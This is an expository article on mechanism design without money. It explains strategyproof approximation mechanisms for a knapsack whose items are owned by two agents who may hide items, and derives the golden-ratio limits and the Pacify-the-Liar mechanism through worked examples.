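# Strategyproof approximation mechanisms for allocating indivisible items between two agents

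## The problem: private information, no payments and a guaranteed share of the optimum

Mechanism design is the study, in economics and computer science, of rules for making decisions when the people concerned, called agents, know things that the decision-maker does not. A mechanism is a fixed rule, possibly randomized, that turns the agents' reports into an outcome. It is strategyproof if no agent can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. One family of problems concerns indivisible items, such as research projects or hospital scans, which a decision-maker must either take whole or leave out. If the items belong to agents who care only about their own, a rule that always picks the most valuable selection gives them a reason to hide some items. A strategyproof mechanism removes that reason but usually loses some value, and researchers study how small the loss can be.

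Suppose a knapsack has capacity 10 and every item's value equals its size. Agent 1 owns items of size 6 and 5, and agent 2 owns one item of size 4.5. The 6 does not fit with either of the others, so the best selection is the 5 and the 4.5, worth 9.5 in total and 5 to agent 1. If agent 1 hides the 5, a decision-maker who picks the best selection from the two remaining items will pack the 6 alone. Agent 1 gains 1, agent 2 loses 4.5, and the total falls by 3.5 to 6, about 63% of the optimum.

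*Packing a Knapsack with Items Owned by Strategic Agents* (Cembrano, Klimm and Knaack, 2024) gives a similar example of a funding agency with a budget of 1. Researcher A has two proposals, costing 1/2 and 2/3, and researcher B has one that costs 1/2. Each proposal is worth what it costs. By withdrawing the cheaper proposal, A raises A's own funding from 1/2 to 2/3 but cuts the total value from 1 to 2/3.

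### The knapsack with owned items

The ordinary knapsack problem is to find the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited capacity. In the strategic version, each item also belongs to exactly one agent. E is the finite set of items, and the knapsack has capacity C > 0. Item i has size sᵢ > 0 and value vᵢ > 0, and we assume sᵢ ≤ C because a larger item could never be packed. Eₐ is the set of items that agent a owns, so with two agents E splits into E₁ and E₂. A set S of items has total size s(S) and total value v(S), and it is feasible if s(S) ≤ C. The optimum, OPT(E), is the feasible set of greatest value, with ties broken by a fixed rule.

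A deterministic mechanism M takes the reported items and returns a feasible set M(E) of them. Agent a's utility, vₐ(M(E)), is the total value of a's own items in that set. The two utilities add up to the value packed, which the designer wants to maximise. An agent's individual optimum is the most valuable feasible set consisting only of that agent's items. In the example, it is worth 6 for agent 1 and 4.5 for agent 2.

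In this model, the existence of an item is private, but anyone who sees the item can tell its size, value and owner. *Mechanism Design without Money via Stable Matching* (Chen, Gravin and Lu, 2011) studies this knapsack problem as one case of a wider class of packing problems. It gives the example of goods with a known market price, where only the producer knows which ones it can make.

### Honesty and the guarantee

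A deterministic mechanism is strategyproof against hiding if, for every set of items E, every agent a, and every smaller set E′ that results from E when a leaves out some of a's own items,

vₐ(M(E)) ≥ vₐ(M(E′)).

The words "every set of items E" express the condition "whatever the others report". E may contain any items of agent 2, so agent 1 never has to guess what agent 2 is doing.

A mechanism's guarantee is the smallest share of the optimal value that it achieves on any instance when the agents report honestly. A mechanism guarantees α, a number between 0 and 1, if v(M(E)) ≥ α · v(OPT(E)) for every instance E. For a randomized mechanism, the expected value packed replaces v(M(E)).

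Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The rule "always pack the optimum" has a guarantee of 1, but the example shows that it is not strategyproof. The rule "always pack agent 1's individual optimum" is strategyproof, because leaving items out can only make agent 1's best set worse and agent 2 has no influence on the outcome. Its guarantee is 0, since agent 1's items may be worth almost nothing while agent 2's are very valuable.

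Choosing between the two agents' individual optima with a fair coin does better. Agent 1's part of the overall optimum is a feasible set of agent 1's items, so it is worth no more than agent 1's individual optimum, and the same holds for agent 2. The two individual optima together are therefore worth at least OPT(E). The coin yields half their sum on average, which guarantees at least 1/2 of OPT(E). In the example, it yields 5.25 on average, or 55% of 9.5.

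This coin toss is universally strategyproof, meaning that it is a lottery over deterministic mechanisms that are each strategyproof. Honesty is therefore optimal even for an agent who has seen how the coin fell. A weaker property, strategyproofness in expectation, requires only that honesty maximise an agent's expected value. In the example, suppose that a lottery packs either the 5 and the 4.5 or just the 6, with equal probability, when it is given all three items, and that when the 5 is missing it packs the 6 with probability 11/12 and the 4.5 with probability 1/12. Agent 1 expects 5.5 in both cases, so hiding the 5 gains nothing on average. But an agent 1 who learned that the draw would select the 5 and the 4.5 would want to hide the 5, because doing so would raise its value from 5 to 6 with probability at least 5/6. Strategyproofness in expectation therefore relies on agents not knowing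 the draw and, as Chen and colleagues specify, being risk-neutral.

Many papers state guarantees as ratios of at least 1, where a mechanism with ratio ρ always achieves at least 1/ρ of the optimum. *Selfish Knapsack* (Feigenbaum and Johnson, 2017) gives a randomised mechanism with a ratio of (5 + 4√2)/7, about 1.522, for two agents who can hide items. It therefore guarantees 7/(5 + 4√2), or about 0.657, of the optimum. A lower bound on the ratio is an upper bound on the guaranteed share. For deterministic mechanisms when agents can hide items, the ratio cannot be below 1.618, so the share cannot exceed 0.618.

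### What an agent may know and the designer may not

Hiding is a realistic concern in some applications, such as funding. An agency can have experts assess a proposal and can check its budget, but it cannot see a second proposal that the applicant chose not to submit. Cembrano and colleagues restrict their model to hiding because a designer can easily detect and punish invented items or wrong sizes, but cannot tell an incomplete list from a complete one.

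The best-documented case of withholding comes from kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In the United States, hospitals may submit their patient–donor pairs to national platforms, which arrange swaps across hospitals, or match them internally. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, traced every American exchange transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 and found that 62% took place within a single hospital and outside the three largest platforms. In their example, a hospital with two easily matched pairs can carry out two transplants on its own. If it submits both pairs to the largest platform, each has a probability of about 0.8 of a match, so the hospital expects only 1.6 transplants for its own patients, even though the platform could use the two pairs to produce more than two transplants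 overall.

The 62% reflects more than strategic hiding, because the same study finds that fees, testing and paperwork also keep hospitals away from the platforms.

A hospital can also still match a withheld pair in-house. *Strategyproof Mechanisms Without Money for 2-Exchange Systems* (Cembrano, Klimm and colleagues, 2026) treats kidney exchange as a separate model for this reason. In the knapsack, a hidden item earns its owner nothing directly, so hiding it can benefit the owner only by changing what the mechanism packs.

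Agents may also invent items. Suppose agent 1 owns only the 6 and agent 2 only the 4.5. The optimum is the 6. If agent 2 also reports a nonexistent item of 5, the optimum appears to be the 5 and the 4.5, so agent 2 gets 4.5 instead of nothing, and the real value packed falls from 6 to 4.5. In research funding, Feigenbaum and Johnson write, a fake item is a proposal that the scientist does not seriously intend to pursue.

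That is in tension with the view that fakes are easy to detect, though detection depends largely on what happens after the decision. People can notice when a project never starts, and Chen and colleagues mention a penalty for agents who cannot deliver a chosen item. *Selfish Knapsack* (Feigenbaum and Johnson, 2015), an earlier and longer version of Feigenbaum and Johnson's paper, describes doctors who share one MRI machine and want the most benefit for their own patients. A doctor might leave out necessary but less urgent scans, or book harmless scans that nobody needs. The needless scans are harder to detect than a project that never starts, because they do take place and leave no empty slot.

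When nobody owns the items and the agents value them differently, the private information is how much each agent wants each item. With a single item and no money, a mechanism can do little, because every agent who wants the item will report the highest value the rules permit. A mechanism can do more with several items, because it can make an agent choose among them. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and Zhang, 2026) studies mechanisms of this kind.

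### What payments would do

If the designer could charge the agents, the loss would in principle disappear. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the optimum and charges each agent for the harm its presence does to the others. Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The VCG Mechanism*, define this payment as the value the others could have had without the agent, minus the value they get with the agent there.

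On the example, an honest agent 1 pays nothing, because agent 2 gets 4.5 with or without agent 1. Agent 1 keeps the full 5. If agent 1 hides the 5, the mechanism packs the 6, agent 2 gets nothing, and agent 1 owes 4.5. That leaves 1.5, so the trick has become a bad bargain. (Agent 2 pays 1 under honest reports, since agent 1 could have had 6 alone and gets 5.)

In general, agent 1's value after the payment is the total value packed minus what agent 2 could have had alone. Agent 1's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so agent 1, like the designer, wants the total to be as large as possible. Hiding an item can't raise the total, because it only leaves fewer items to choose from.

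In many of the settings that motivate the theory, though, mechanisms cannot use payments. Under the United States Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023), trading a human organ for transplantation is punishable by a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Paired donation is exempt only if no other valuable consideration changes hands. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, cite ethical objections to payments in political decisions and the difficulty of collecting money securely on the internet. It would also be odd for a funding agency to charge applicants for the projects they displaced.

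### Approximation in place of money

Procaccia and Tennenholtz built a research programme on this. They proposed deliberately giving up the optimum, even where it is easy to compute, to obtain honesty without payments, and measuring the loss as a worst-case ratio. Computer scientists had used approximation in mechanism design for years, but mostly because the optimum was too hard to compute, and they relied on payments to keep agents honest. Economists had long studied mechanisms without money, for instance in school admissions and voting, but they judged outcomes by yes-or-no properties, which don't measure how much value a mechanism loses. One such property is Pareto efficiency, which holds when no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

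Procaccia and Tennenholtz's test case was placing a facility, such as a library, on a street where each resident wants it close by. If the aim is to minimise the sum of the distances, choosing the median resident's address is optimal and strategyproof. If the aim is to minimise the longest distance anyone has to travel, the best location is the midpoint between the two outermost residents, but either of them can move it closer by claiming to live further out. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a longest distance below twice the smallest possible, and that no randomised one can guarantee less than one and a half times the smallest possible. They also gave mechanisms that achieve both bounds.

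The programme has to keep to structured problems of this kind. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if agents may rank three or more outcomes in any order and each outcome can win, then every deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. The theorem does not apply to the knapsack with owned items because the agents' preferences have a known form and they can lie in only a few ways.

An early version of the article circulated in November 2008. Procaccia and Tennenholtz cite precursors, including work on learning from self-interested sources of data. Others soon applied the idea to matching, assigning jobs to machines and dividing unowned items. Facility location remains the most active area. *Truthful Facility Location with Candidate Locations and Limited Resources* (2025) describes "a rich collection of models" that has grown out of the framework.

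### One hidden item at a time

A lemma by Cembrano and colleagues shows that a deterministic mechanism is strategyproof on a class of instances if no agent in any of those instances can gain by hiding a single item. The class must be closed under removal, meaning that deleting an item from any instance in the class gives another instance in the class. The class of all knapsack instances meets this condition, as does the class of those in which every item's value equals its size. For an agent with ten items, a proof then has to consider only ten ways of hiding items instead of 1,023.

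For the proof, suppose that with the items E some agent a gains by hiding the items j₁, …, jₖ. Remove them one at a time. Let R₀ be E itself, let R₁ be E without j₁, let R₂ be E without j₁ and j₂, and so on down to Rₖ, from which all k items are missing. Now follow agent a's utility along the sequence

vₐ(M(R₀)), vₐ(M(R₁)), …, vₐ(M(Rₖ)).

Agent a gains by hiding all k items, so the last number is larger than the first. The sequence must therefore rise at some step, say from Rₚ to Rₚ₊₁. Let Rₚ be the true set of items. This set belongs to the class and contains jₚ₊₁, which a owns. Because the sequence rises at this step, a gains by hiding jₚ₊₁ alone. This proves the lemma.

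The proof may find a profitable lie in a smaller instance than the one it started from. An agent may gain by hiding two items together but not by hiding either one alone, in which case hiding one becomes profitable only after the other has been removed from the instance. Anyone who uses the lemma must therefore check whether hiding a single item is profitable in every instance of the class.

The proof also assumes that hidden items are worthless to their owner. Agent a's utility at each step therefore depends only on what the mechanism packs, and Rₚ can be used in place of the truth. The proof would not carry over as it stands to hospitals that can match their withheld pairs internally. It does extend to randomized mechanisms. With expected utilities in the sequence, the same steps prove the lemma for strategyproofness in expectation. Cembrano and colleagues state the lemma in that form,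 for feasibility rules far more general than a knapsack's capacity.

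## Why honesty must cost value when items can be hidden

The knapsack of capacity 10 from the previous section shows that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than 75% of the optimum. The full list contains agent 1's items of size 6 and 5 and agent 2's item of size 4.5. The short list is what remains when agent 1 hides the 5. On the short list, the 6 and the 4.5 do not fit together, so the mechanism can pack only one of them. If it packs the 6, agent 1 can secure 6 by hiding the 5, so a strategyproof mechanism must give agent 1 at least 6 on the full list as well. Only packing the 6 alone does that, and it achieves 63% of the optimum of 9.5. If the mechanism instead packs the 4.5 on the short list, it can pack the optimum on the full list, but it achieves only 4.5 out of 6, or 75%, on the short list.

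The general method compares two instances, one with agent 1's full list of items and one with a single item hidden. Suppose every selection that achieves a share α of the optimum on the shorter list gives agent 1 more value than any selection that achieves a share α of the full list's optimum. Then agent 1 gains by hiding the item under any mechanism that achieves α on both lists, so no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee α. The same argument applies to lotteries, with expected values in place of values.

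Researchers have used such comparisons in several problems with hidden information. *Mix and Match* (2010), on kidney exchange between hospitals, compares a graph of compatible patient–donor pairs with the same graph after one hospital has hidden two of its pairs. Cembrano and colleagues (2026) apply the method to matchings.

### The deterministic limit of 0.618

The 75% depends on the numbers in the example, and better-chosen numbers give a lower ceiling. Feigenbaum and Johnson use a knapsack of capacity 1 and three items:

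- Agent 1's large item has size 1 and value t, where t is greater than 1.
- Agent 2's item has size 1/2 and value 1.
- Agent 1's small item has size 1/2 and value t − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. It is on the full list only.

Feigenbaum and Johnson set t to its final value from the start, but keeping it as a variable shows where that value comes from. The large item fills the whole knapsack. On the short list, a mechanism that packs agent 2's item gets a value of 1, which is 1/t of the achievable value t.

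A mechanism that packs the large item on the short list is optimal there but loses value on the full list. Agent 1 could get t by hiding the small item, so a strategyproof mechanism must give agent 1 at least t for reporting truthfully. The small item is worth only t − ε and doesn't fit beside the large one, so the mechanism must pack the large item again. The total is then t, although the small item and agent 2's item together would have yielded t + 1 − ε. With ε close to zero, the mechanism's share of the optimal value is close to t/(t + 1).

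A designer can choose whichever loss is smaller, so the larger of the two shares is the ceiling that a given t proves.

| t | Share if the mechanism packs agent 2's item, 1/t | Share if it packs the large item, t/(t + 1) | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 0.769 | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

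As t grows, 1/t falls and t/(t + 1) rises, so the ceiling is lowest where they are equal:

1/t = t/(t + 1), which is the same as t² = t + 1.

The positive solution is the golden ratio φ = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, and the ceiling is 1/φ, about 0.618.

ε cannot be zero, because then agent 1 would be equally happy with either of its items, and the mechanism could pack the optimum on the full list without giving agent 1 a reason to hide an item. With ε = 0.01, the share on the full list is 0.6204, slightly above 0.618. But for any guarantee above 0.618, some ε is small enough to rule it out.

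Feigenbaum and Johnson write that the golden ratio surprised them, because they had started from general parameters and optimised, and they wonder whether it has a simple explanation. For deterministic mechanisms, it has a fairly simple one. Agent 2's item is worth 1, the large item is worth t, and the best selection from the full list is worth about t + 1. If the mechanism packs agent 2's item on the short list, the ratio of the best value to the value obtained is t to 1. If it packs the large item on the full list, the ratio is t + 1 to t. Setting these ratios equal gives the classical definition of the golden ratio, in which the whole is to the larger part as the larger part is to the smaller.

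The proof assumes that agent 1 will lie to gain only ε, but a weaker limit holds even if agents ignore small gains. In their 2026 paper, Cembrano and colleagues define a relaxed property, β-strategyproofness, under which no agent can multiply its value by more than β by hiding items. The proof can be adapted to this property by making the small item worth just under t/β. Packing the large item then achieves about t/(1 + t/β) on the full list, and the two losses balance when βt² = t + β. If agents ignore gains of up to 10%, so that β = 1.1, the limit rises only from 0.618 to 0.644. Even if they ignored any gain short of a doubling, it would be 0.781.

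### The same limit when value equals size

The three items differ in density, which is value per unit of size. With t = φ, the large item has density 1.618, agent 2's item has density 2, and the small item has density about 3.24. These differences might seem to cause the problem, by letting agent 1 push a bulky, low-density item into the knapsack. If so, the problem would disappear if all items had the same density.

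Cembrano and colleagues show that it does not. They keep agent 1's values at φ and φ − ε and agent 2's at 1, give every item a size equal to its value, and set the capacity to φ + 1 − ε. If the items are projects and the capacity is a budget, then with ε = 0.01, agent 1 has projects costing 1.618 and 1.608, agent 2 has one costing 1, and the budget is 2.608. Agent 1's cheaper project and agent 2's project use up the budget exactly. Agent 1's more expensive project and agent 2's project exceed it by 0.01, and agent 1's two projects together are far over budget.

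Their proof starts from the full list of projects. Funding only the more expensive project achieves 1.618 out of 2.608, or 0.6204. A mechanism that guarantees more than 0.6204 must therefore fund the cheaper project and agent 2's, which gives agent 1 a value of 1.608. If agent 1 hides the cheaper project, a strategyproof mechanism cannot fund the more expensive one, because agent 1 would gain 0.01 by hiding. The mechanism can then achieve at most 1 out of 1.618, or 0.618, by funding agent 2's project. As before, a smaller ε brings the ceiling arbitrarily close to 0.618.

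So a funding agency that considers all proposals equally good value for money faces the same limit as one that ranks them. In this special case the limit is also exact, because a mechanism described in a later section reaches it.

### The limit for lotteries: 0.917

On the short list, a lottery can pack the large item with a probability between 0 and 1, rather than always or never. This lowers the value agent 1 can expect from hiding, and the lottery can then pack the better selection often enough on the full list.

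To limit what lotteries can do, Feigenbaum and Johnson change one number. The small item is now worth 1, like agent 2's item, while the large item is still worth t, with t between 1 and 2. Let p be the probability that the mechanism packs the large item on the short list, and p′ the probability that it does so on the full list. A strategyproof mechanism that guarantees α must satisfy three inequalities:

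(I) pt + (1 − p) ≥ αt

(II) p′t + 2(1 − p′) ≥ 2α

(III) p′t + (1 − p′) ≥ pt

Inequality (I) is the guarantee on the short list, where the optimum is t and the mechanism gets at most 1 when it leaves out the large item. Inequality (II) is the guarantee on the full list, where the two items of size 1/2 are worth 2 together. Inequality (III) is the honesty condition. Its left side is the most agent 1 can expect from reporting both items, and its right side is what agent 1 expects from hiding the small one.

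The guarantee on the short list requires a high p, and the guarantee on the full list requires a low p′. Solving for each gives

p ≥ (αt − 1)/(t − 1) and p′ ≤ 2(1 − α)/(2 − t).

Honesty pulls the other way, since (III) is easiest to satisfy when p is low and p′ is high. The three can hold together only if (III) holds with p at its minimum and p′ at its maximum. Putting those values in and solving for α gives

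1/α ≥ 2/t − 4 + 4t − t².

The right side is the loss that a given t forces, written as a ratio. Its slope is zero where t³ − 2t² + 1 = 0, which factors into (t − 1)(t² − t − 1) = 0. At t = 1 there is no loss. The only other solution between 1 and 2 is again the golden ratio, where the right side equals 5φ − 7, or about 1.09. Feigenbaum and Johnson write this number as (5√5 − 9)/2. Therefore, no randomised strategyproof mechanism can guarantee more than 1/(5φ − 7), about 0.917. I don't know of a picture as simple as the golden section that explains why the golden ratio appears here too.

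With t = φ and α = 0.917, p must be at least 0.783 and p′ at most 0.433. Agent 1 then expects at most about 1.27 from honesty (1 + 0.433 × 0.618) and at least about 1.27 from hiding (0.783 × 1.618), so honesty can only just match hiding. Raising α to 0.95 would require a p of at least 0.869 and a p′ of at most 0.262. Agent 1 would then expect at most 1.16 from honesty and at least 1.41 from hiding.

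This limit does not depend on density either. Cembrano and colleagues obtain it when each item's size equals its value (φ, 1 and 1) and the capacity is 2, which allows the same selections.

Inequality (III) involves only expected values, so the limit holds for mechanisms that are strategyproof in expectation, and therefore for universally strategyproof ones. For the latter, the items from the deterministic proof give a tighter limit. Set t = 2, so that the large item is worth 2, the small item is worth just under 2, and agent 2's item is worth 1. Let q be the probability that a universally strategyproof mechanism draws a rule that packs the large item on the short list. Every such rule is itself strategyproof, so it must also pack the large item on the full list. The expected share of the optimum is then at most (1 + q)/2 on the short list and about 1 − q/3 on the full list. Both bounds equal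 0.8 at q = 3/5, and any other q makes one of them smaller. A universally strategyproof mechanism therefore loses at least a fifth of the optimum in the worst case.

### How far the limits reach

In all these proofs, only agent 1 hides items. Feigenbaum and Johnson point out that their limits hold even when only one of the two agents is strategic, so knowing agent 2's items for certain would not help a designer. The limits also hold for more than two agents, because one can add agents who own nothing.

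The limits come entirely from requiring honesty, not from a lack of computing time. The ordinary knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time, but fast methods can come as close to the optimum as one likes. With three items, anyone can find the optimum by hand. A faster computer would therefore not recover any of the 38% that a deterministic mechanism may lose.

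The limits on strategyproof mechanisms also apply to mechanisms under which agents lie predictably. Feigenbaum and Johnson show this with the revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design. Suppose that under some mechanism each agent has a best report whatever the others do, and that this report leaves out certain items. The designer can instead ask for complete lists, leave out those items on the agents' behalf and run the old mechanism on the rest. Honesty is now optimal and the outcome is the same, so the old mechanism is subject to the same limits. The limits do not directly cover mechanisms under which an agent's best report depends on what the others report.

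The knapsack matters only because it determines which items can be selected together. In the published version of their paper, Feigenbaum and Johnson place the knapsack problem in a wider "hiding class" of problems, in which agents can hide some possible solutions from the designer. For instance, a matching problem on a path of three edges allows the same selections if the middle edge represents the large item.

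There may be no mechanism that reaches a given ceiling. Deterministic mechanisms reach their ceiling of 0.618 when only one agent can hide items, or when value equals size. For two strategic agents and arbitrary densities, the best deterministic guarantee that Cembrano and colleagues list is 1/2. The gap is wider for lotteries, where Feigenbaum and Johnson's mechanism guarantees 0.657 and the ceiling is 0.917.

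Better proofs might close part of these gaps. Any proof of a deterministic limit below 0.618 would have to let both agents hide items, because a deterministic mechanism already reaches 0.618 when only one agent is strategic. Feigenbaum and Johnson leave open whether additional strategic agents make the achievable guarantee worse.

Proving a lower limit for lotteries that are strategyproof in expectation would require different items. For the large item worth φ and the two items worth 1, one lottery uses the probabilities 0.783 and 0.433 when both agents have something to pack and the large item is among the reports, and packs the optimum in every other case. With the unrounded probabilities, neither agent can gain by hiding any of the three items, and the lottery achieves at least 0.917 of the optimum on every list they can report.

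## Falling back on one agent's optimum

Let z₁ and z₂ be the values of agent 1's and agent 2's individual optima. A deterministic mechanism can guarantee half of the optimum by packing agent 1's individual optimum if z₁ ≥ z₂ and agent 2's otherwise. In the knapsack of capacity 10, where agent 1 owns the items of size 6 and 5 and agent 2 owns the item of size 4.5, the mechanism packs the item of size 6. It would do the same if agent 1 hid the item of size 5.

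An agent never gains by hiding items under this rule. The agent with the more valuable individual optimum receives all of it, and no feasible set could give that agent more. The other agent receives nothing, and hiding items can only lower its individual optimum, which was already too small to be selected.

As with the coin toss, the guarantee holds because z₁ + z₂ is at least the value of the joint optimum, so the larger of the two is at least half that value. This mechanism always yields the larger one, while the coin toss yields their average, so this mechanism never does worse and needs no randomness. With n agents, the individual optima are together worth at least the joint optimum, so the largest is worth at least 1/n of it.

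The mechanism cannot guarantee more than 1/2 of the optimal value. If each agent owns one item of size 5 and value 5, the mechanism packs only one of them, although both would fit.

Half of the knapsack stays empty in that example. After packing the winner's individual optimum, the mechanism could fill the remaining space with the most valuable selection of the other agent's items that fits. This is still strategyproof, because the losing agent can't change who wins or how much space is left, and so does best by offering all its items. The modified mechanism packs both items of size 5 in the example, but its guarantee is still only 1/2. Suppose value equals size, agent 1 owns items of size 5.1 and 5, and agent 2 owns an item of size 5. Agent 1's individual optimum is the item of size 5.1, which leaves too little space for agent 2's item. The mechanism therefore packs 5.1 out of a possible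 10, and this ratio approaches 1/2 as the size of the larger item approaches 5.

Even so, 1/2 appears to be the best deterministic guarantee known for two strategic agents and arbitrary densities. In their 2026 review of knapsack results, Cembrano and colleagues list a deterministic mechanism that guarantees 1/3 for any number of agents n, but this improves on 1/n only when n is at least four.

The mechanism has to find each individual optimum exactly, which can take very long if an agent owns many items. A fast approximation could give agents a new reason to hide items. Feigenbaum and Johnson describe a designer who solves short lists exactly and long lists approximately, so an agent with a long list may do better by reporting only the items in its individual optimum. They consider this harmless because it helps the designer search. They suggest letting agents propose their own selections,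 which the designer would adopt if they were better than the computed ones. This removes the reason to hide items but leaves the hard computation to the agents.

### Testing before falling back

Packing only one agent's individual optimum works well when that agent's items are worth far more than the other's, but badly when the agents are evenly matched. A conditional mechanism therefore tests whether one agent's individual optimum is large enough, by some measure, to be packed alone. If so, it packs that set as the fallback. Otherwise it runs a second rule, which can combine items from both agents.

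The test that decides when to fall back can give agents a reason to hide items, even if neither branch seems to. Consider a mechanism that packs everything if all the items fit together and otherwise packs the better individual optimum. Agent 1 owns an item of size 6, agent 2 owns items of sizes 4 and 1, and the capacity is 10. The items have a total size of 11, so the mechanism packs only agent 1's item and agent 2 gets nothing. If agent 2 hides the item of size 1, the remaining items fit exactly and agent 2 gets 4.

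A conditional mechanism is strategyproof if it meets three conditions:

- An agent cannot make the test pass for itself by hiding items.
- An agent cannot stop the test from passing for the other agent by hiding items.
- The second rule is strategyproof.

The mechanism in the example breaks the condition about the other agent, because agent 2 can prevent the fallback on agent 1's optimum.

The three conditions are enough because together they ensure that neither agent can gain by hiding items. If the test passes for agent 1 under honest reports, agent 1 gets its individual optimum and can't do better. If it passes for agent 2, agent 1 gets nothing, and the test still passes for agent 2 whatever agent 1 hides. If it passes for neither agent, agent 1 cannot make it pass for itself by hiding items. Hiding items might make the test pass for agent 2, but then agent 1 gets nothing. If the test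 still passes for neither, the second rule runs on a shorter list, and agent 1 gains nothing because that rule is strategyproof. The same argument holds for agent 2.

Feigenbaum and Johnson use a test that compares an individual optimum with the sum of both. For a threshold τ above 1/2, the test passes for agent 1 if

z₁ ≥ τ · (z₁ + z₂),

and for agent 2 if z₂ meets the same bar. When agent 1 hides items, z₁ can only fall and z₂ stays the same. Agent 1's share of the sum can therefore only fall, and agent 2's can only rise, as the conditions require. The fallback also achieves at least τ of the joint optimum, because the joint optimum is never worth more than the sum.

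With τ = 1/2, the test would always pass for at least one agent, so the second rule would never run and the mechanism would always pack the better individual optimum. A higher threshold makes the fallback better but leaves more instances to the second rule. When the test fails for both agents, neither individual optimum is worth more than τ/(1 − τ) times the other. This factor is 1.5 for τ = 0.6, about 1.92 for τ = 0.657, and 3 for τ = 0.75. The whole mechanism guarantees τ only if the second rule achieves τ on every instance where the test fails for both agents.

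### Why the yardstick is the sum and not the joint optimum

The joint optimum may seem a more natural benchmark than the sum of the individual optima, since a guarantee is a share of the joint optimum. The sum can be nearly twice as large, so a test against it often fails when the fallback would have been a good choice. For example, if agent 1 owns only the 6 and agent 2 only the 4.5, packing the 6 is optimal, but 6 is only 57% of the sum, 10.5.

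But an agent can sometimes lower the joint optimum without lowering its own individual optimum. Take a knapsack of capacity 1, a threshold of 0.657 and three items:

- Agent 1 owns item a, with size 1 and value 1.
- Agent 1 also owns item c, with size 1/2 and value 0.9.
- Agent 2 owns item b, with size 1/2 and value 0.8.

Agent 1's individual optimum is a, worth 1. The joint optimum is c and b, worth 1.7. Under honest reports, a is worth 0.588 of the joint optimum and agent 2's item is worth 0.471 of it, so a test against the joint optimum fails for both agents and the second rule runs. If agent 1 hides c, the joint optimum becomes a, so agent 1's share rises to 1, the test passes, and agent 1 gets a value of 1.

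Agent 1 gains by hiding c under any second rule that keeps the promised guarantee of 0.657. Honesty gives agent 1 an expected value of 1 only if the second rule packs a with certainty, which would yield just 0.588 of the optimum. A second rule that achieves 0.657 must therefore leave an honest agent 1 with less than 1. For instance, if the rule packs the optimum, an honest agent 1 gets 0.9.

When the test uses the sum, hiding c has no effect on the result. Agent 1's individual optimum is 1 and agent 2's is 0.8 whether or not agent 1 reports c, so agent 1's share stays at 1/1.8, or 0.556, and the test fails both times. The drawback is that on the list without c, the mechanism can no longer simply pack a, even though a is then the best selection. In both versions of their paper, Feigenbaum and Johnson explain in a footnote that they chose the sum to preserve strategyproofness.

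A test against the joint optimum breaks only one of the conditions. Agents can make the test pass for themselves, but they can't stop it from passing for someone else. If agent 1 hides items, agent 2's individual optimum stays the same and the joint optimum can only fall, so agent 2's share of it can only rise. A designer can therefore safely use the joint optimum to test the items of an agent who never hides anything.

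### Pacify-the-Liar: one strategic agent

Feigenbaum and Johnson use this in a mechanism they call Pacify-the-Liar, for settings in which only agent 1 may hide items and all the other agents are honest. For example, a company might divide a budget between its own projects, which it knows, and those of a single contractor. There can be any number of honest agents, but the mechanism pools their items, so E₂ denotes all the honest agents' items and z₂ the value of the best feasible set among them.

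The mechanism has a threshold τ and goes through three steps, stopping at the first that applies:

1. If z₁ ≥ τ · (z₁ + z₂), it packs agent 1's individual optimum.
2. If z₂ ≥ τ · v(OPT(E)), it packs the best set of the honest agents' items.
3. Otherwise it lists all feasible selections worth more than z₂/τ and packs the one that gives agent 1 the most.

Step 3 is a compromise in which agent 1 gets its favourite from a list of selections that are all good enough for the designer. The list is never empty, because the mechanism reaches this step only if the joint optimum is worth more than z₂/τ.

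Agent 1 cannot gain by hiding items, whichever step applies when it is honest. In step 1 it already gets its individual optimum. In step 2 it gets nothing, and hiding items cannot increase z₁ or the joint optimum, so step 1 still doesn't apply and step 2 still does. If honesty leads to the compromise, hiding items cannot make step 1 apply, and step 2 would give agent 1 nothing. If the outcome is still a compromise, the bar z₂/τ is unchanged, because it depends only on the honest agents' items. Every selection that clears the bar without the hidden items was also available with them and was worth just as much to agent 1, so hiding items cannot give agent 1 a better favourite.

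The largest possible threshold comes from the guarantee. Steps 1 and 2 achieve at least τ of the optimum by construction. When the mechanism reaches the compromise, the test in step 1 has failed, so z₁ is less than τ of the sum and z₂ is more than the remaining 1 − τ:

z₂ > (1 − τ) · (z₁ + z₂) ≥ (1 − τ) · v(OPT(E)).

The compromise is worth more than z₂/τ, and therefore more than (1 − τ)/τ of the optimum. For the whole mechanism to guarantee τ, this fraction must be at least τ:

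(1 − τ)/τ ≥ τ, which is the same as τ² + τ ≤ 1.

The largest τ that satisfies this is 1/φ, about 0.618. With a threshold of 0.7, the argument would guarantee only 0.43 for the compromise. With a threshold of 0.55, it would guarantee 0.82 for the compromise, but only 0.55 for the other two steps.

The mechanism's ratio of 0.618 matches the limit for deterministic mechanisms. In the three-item proof of that limit, when agent 1 hides the small item, Pacify-the-Liar packs agent 2's item if the large item's value t is less than φ, and the large item otherwise. In both cases it incurs the smaller of the two losses that the proof compares.

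### Two runs of the mechanism

The items are again 6, 5 and 4.5, with capacity 10 and a threshold of 0.618. If agent 1 is honest, z₁ is 6 and z₂ is 4.5. The 6 is 57% of their sum, so step 1 does not apply. The 4.5 is 47% of the joint optimum of 9.5, so step 2 does not apply either. The minimum for the compromise is 4.5/0.618, or about 7.28, and only the 5 and the 4.5 together exceed it. The mechanism therefore packs the optimum of 9.5, and agent 1 gets 5.

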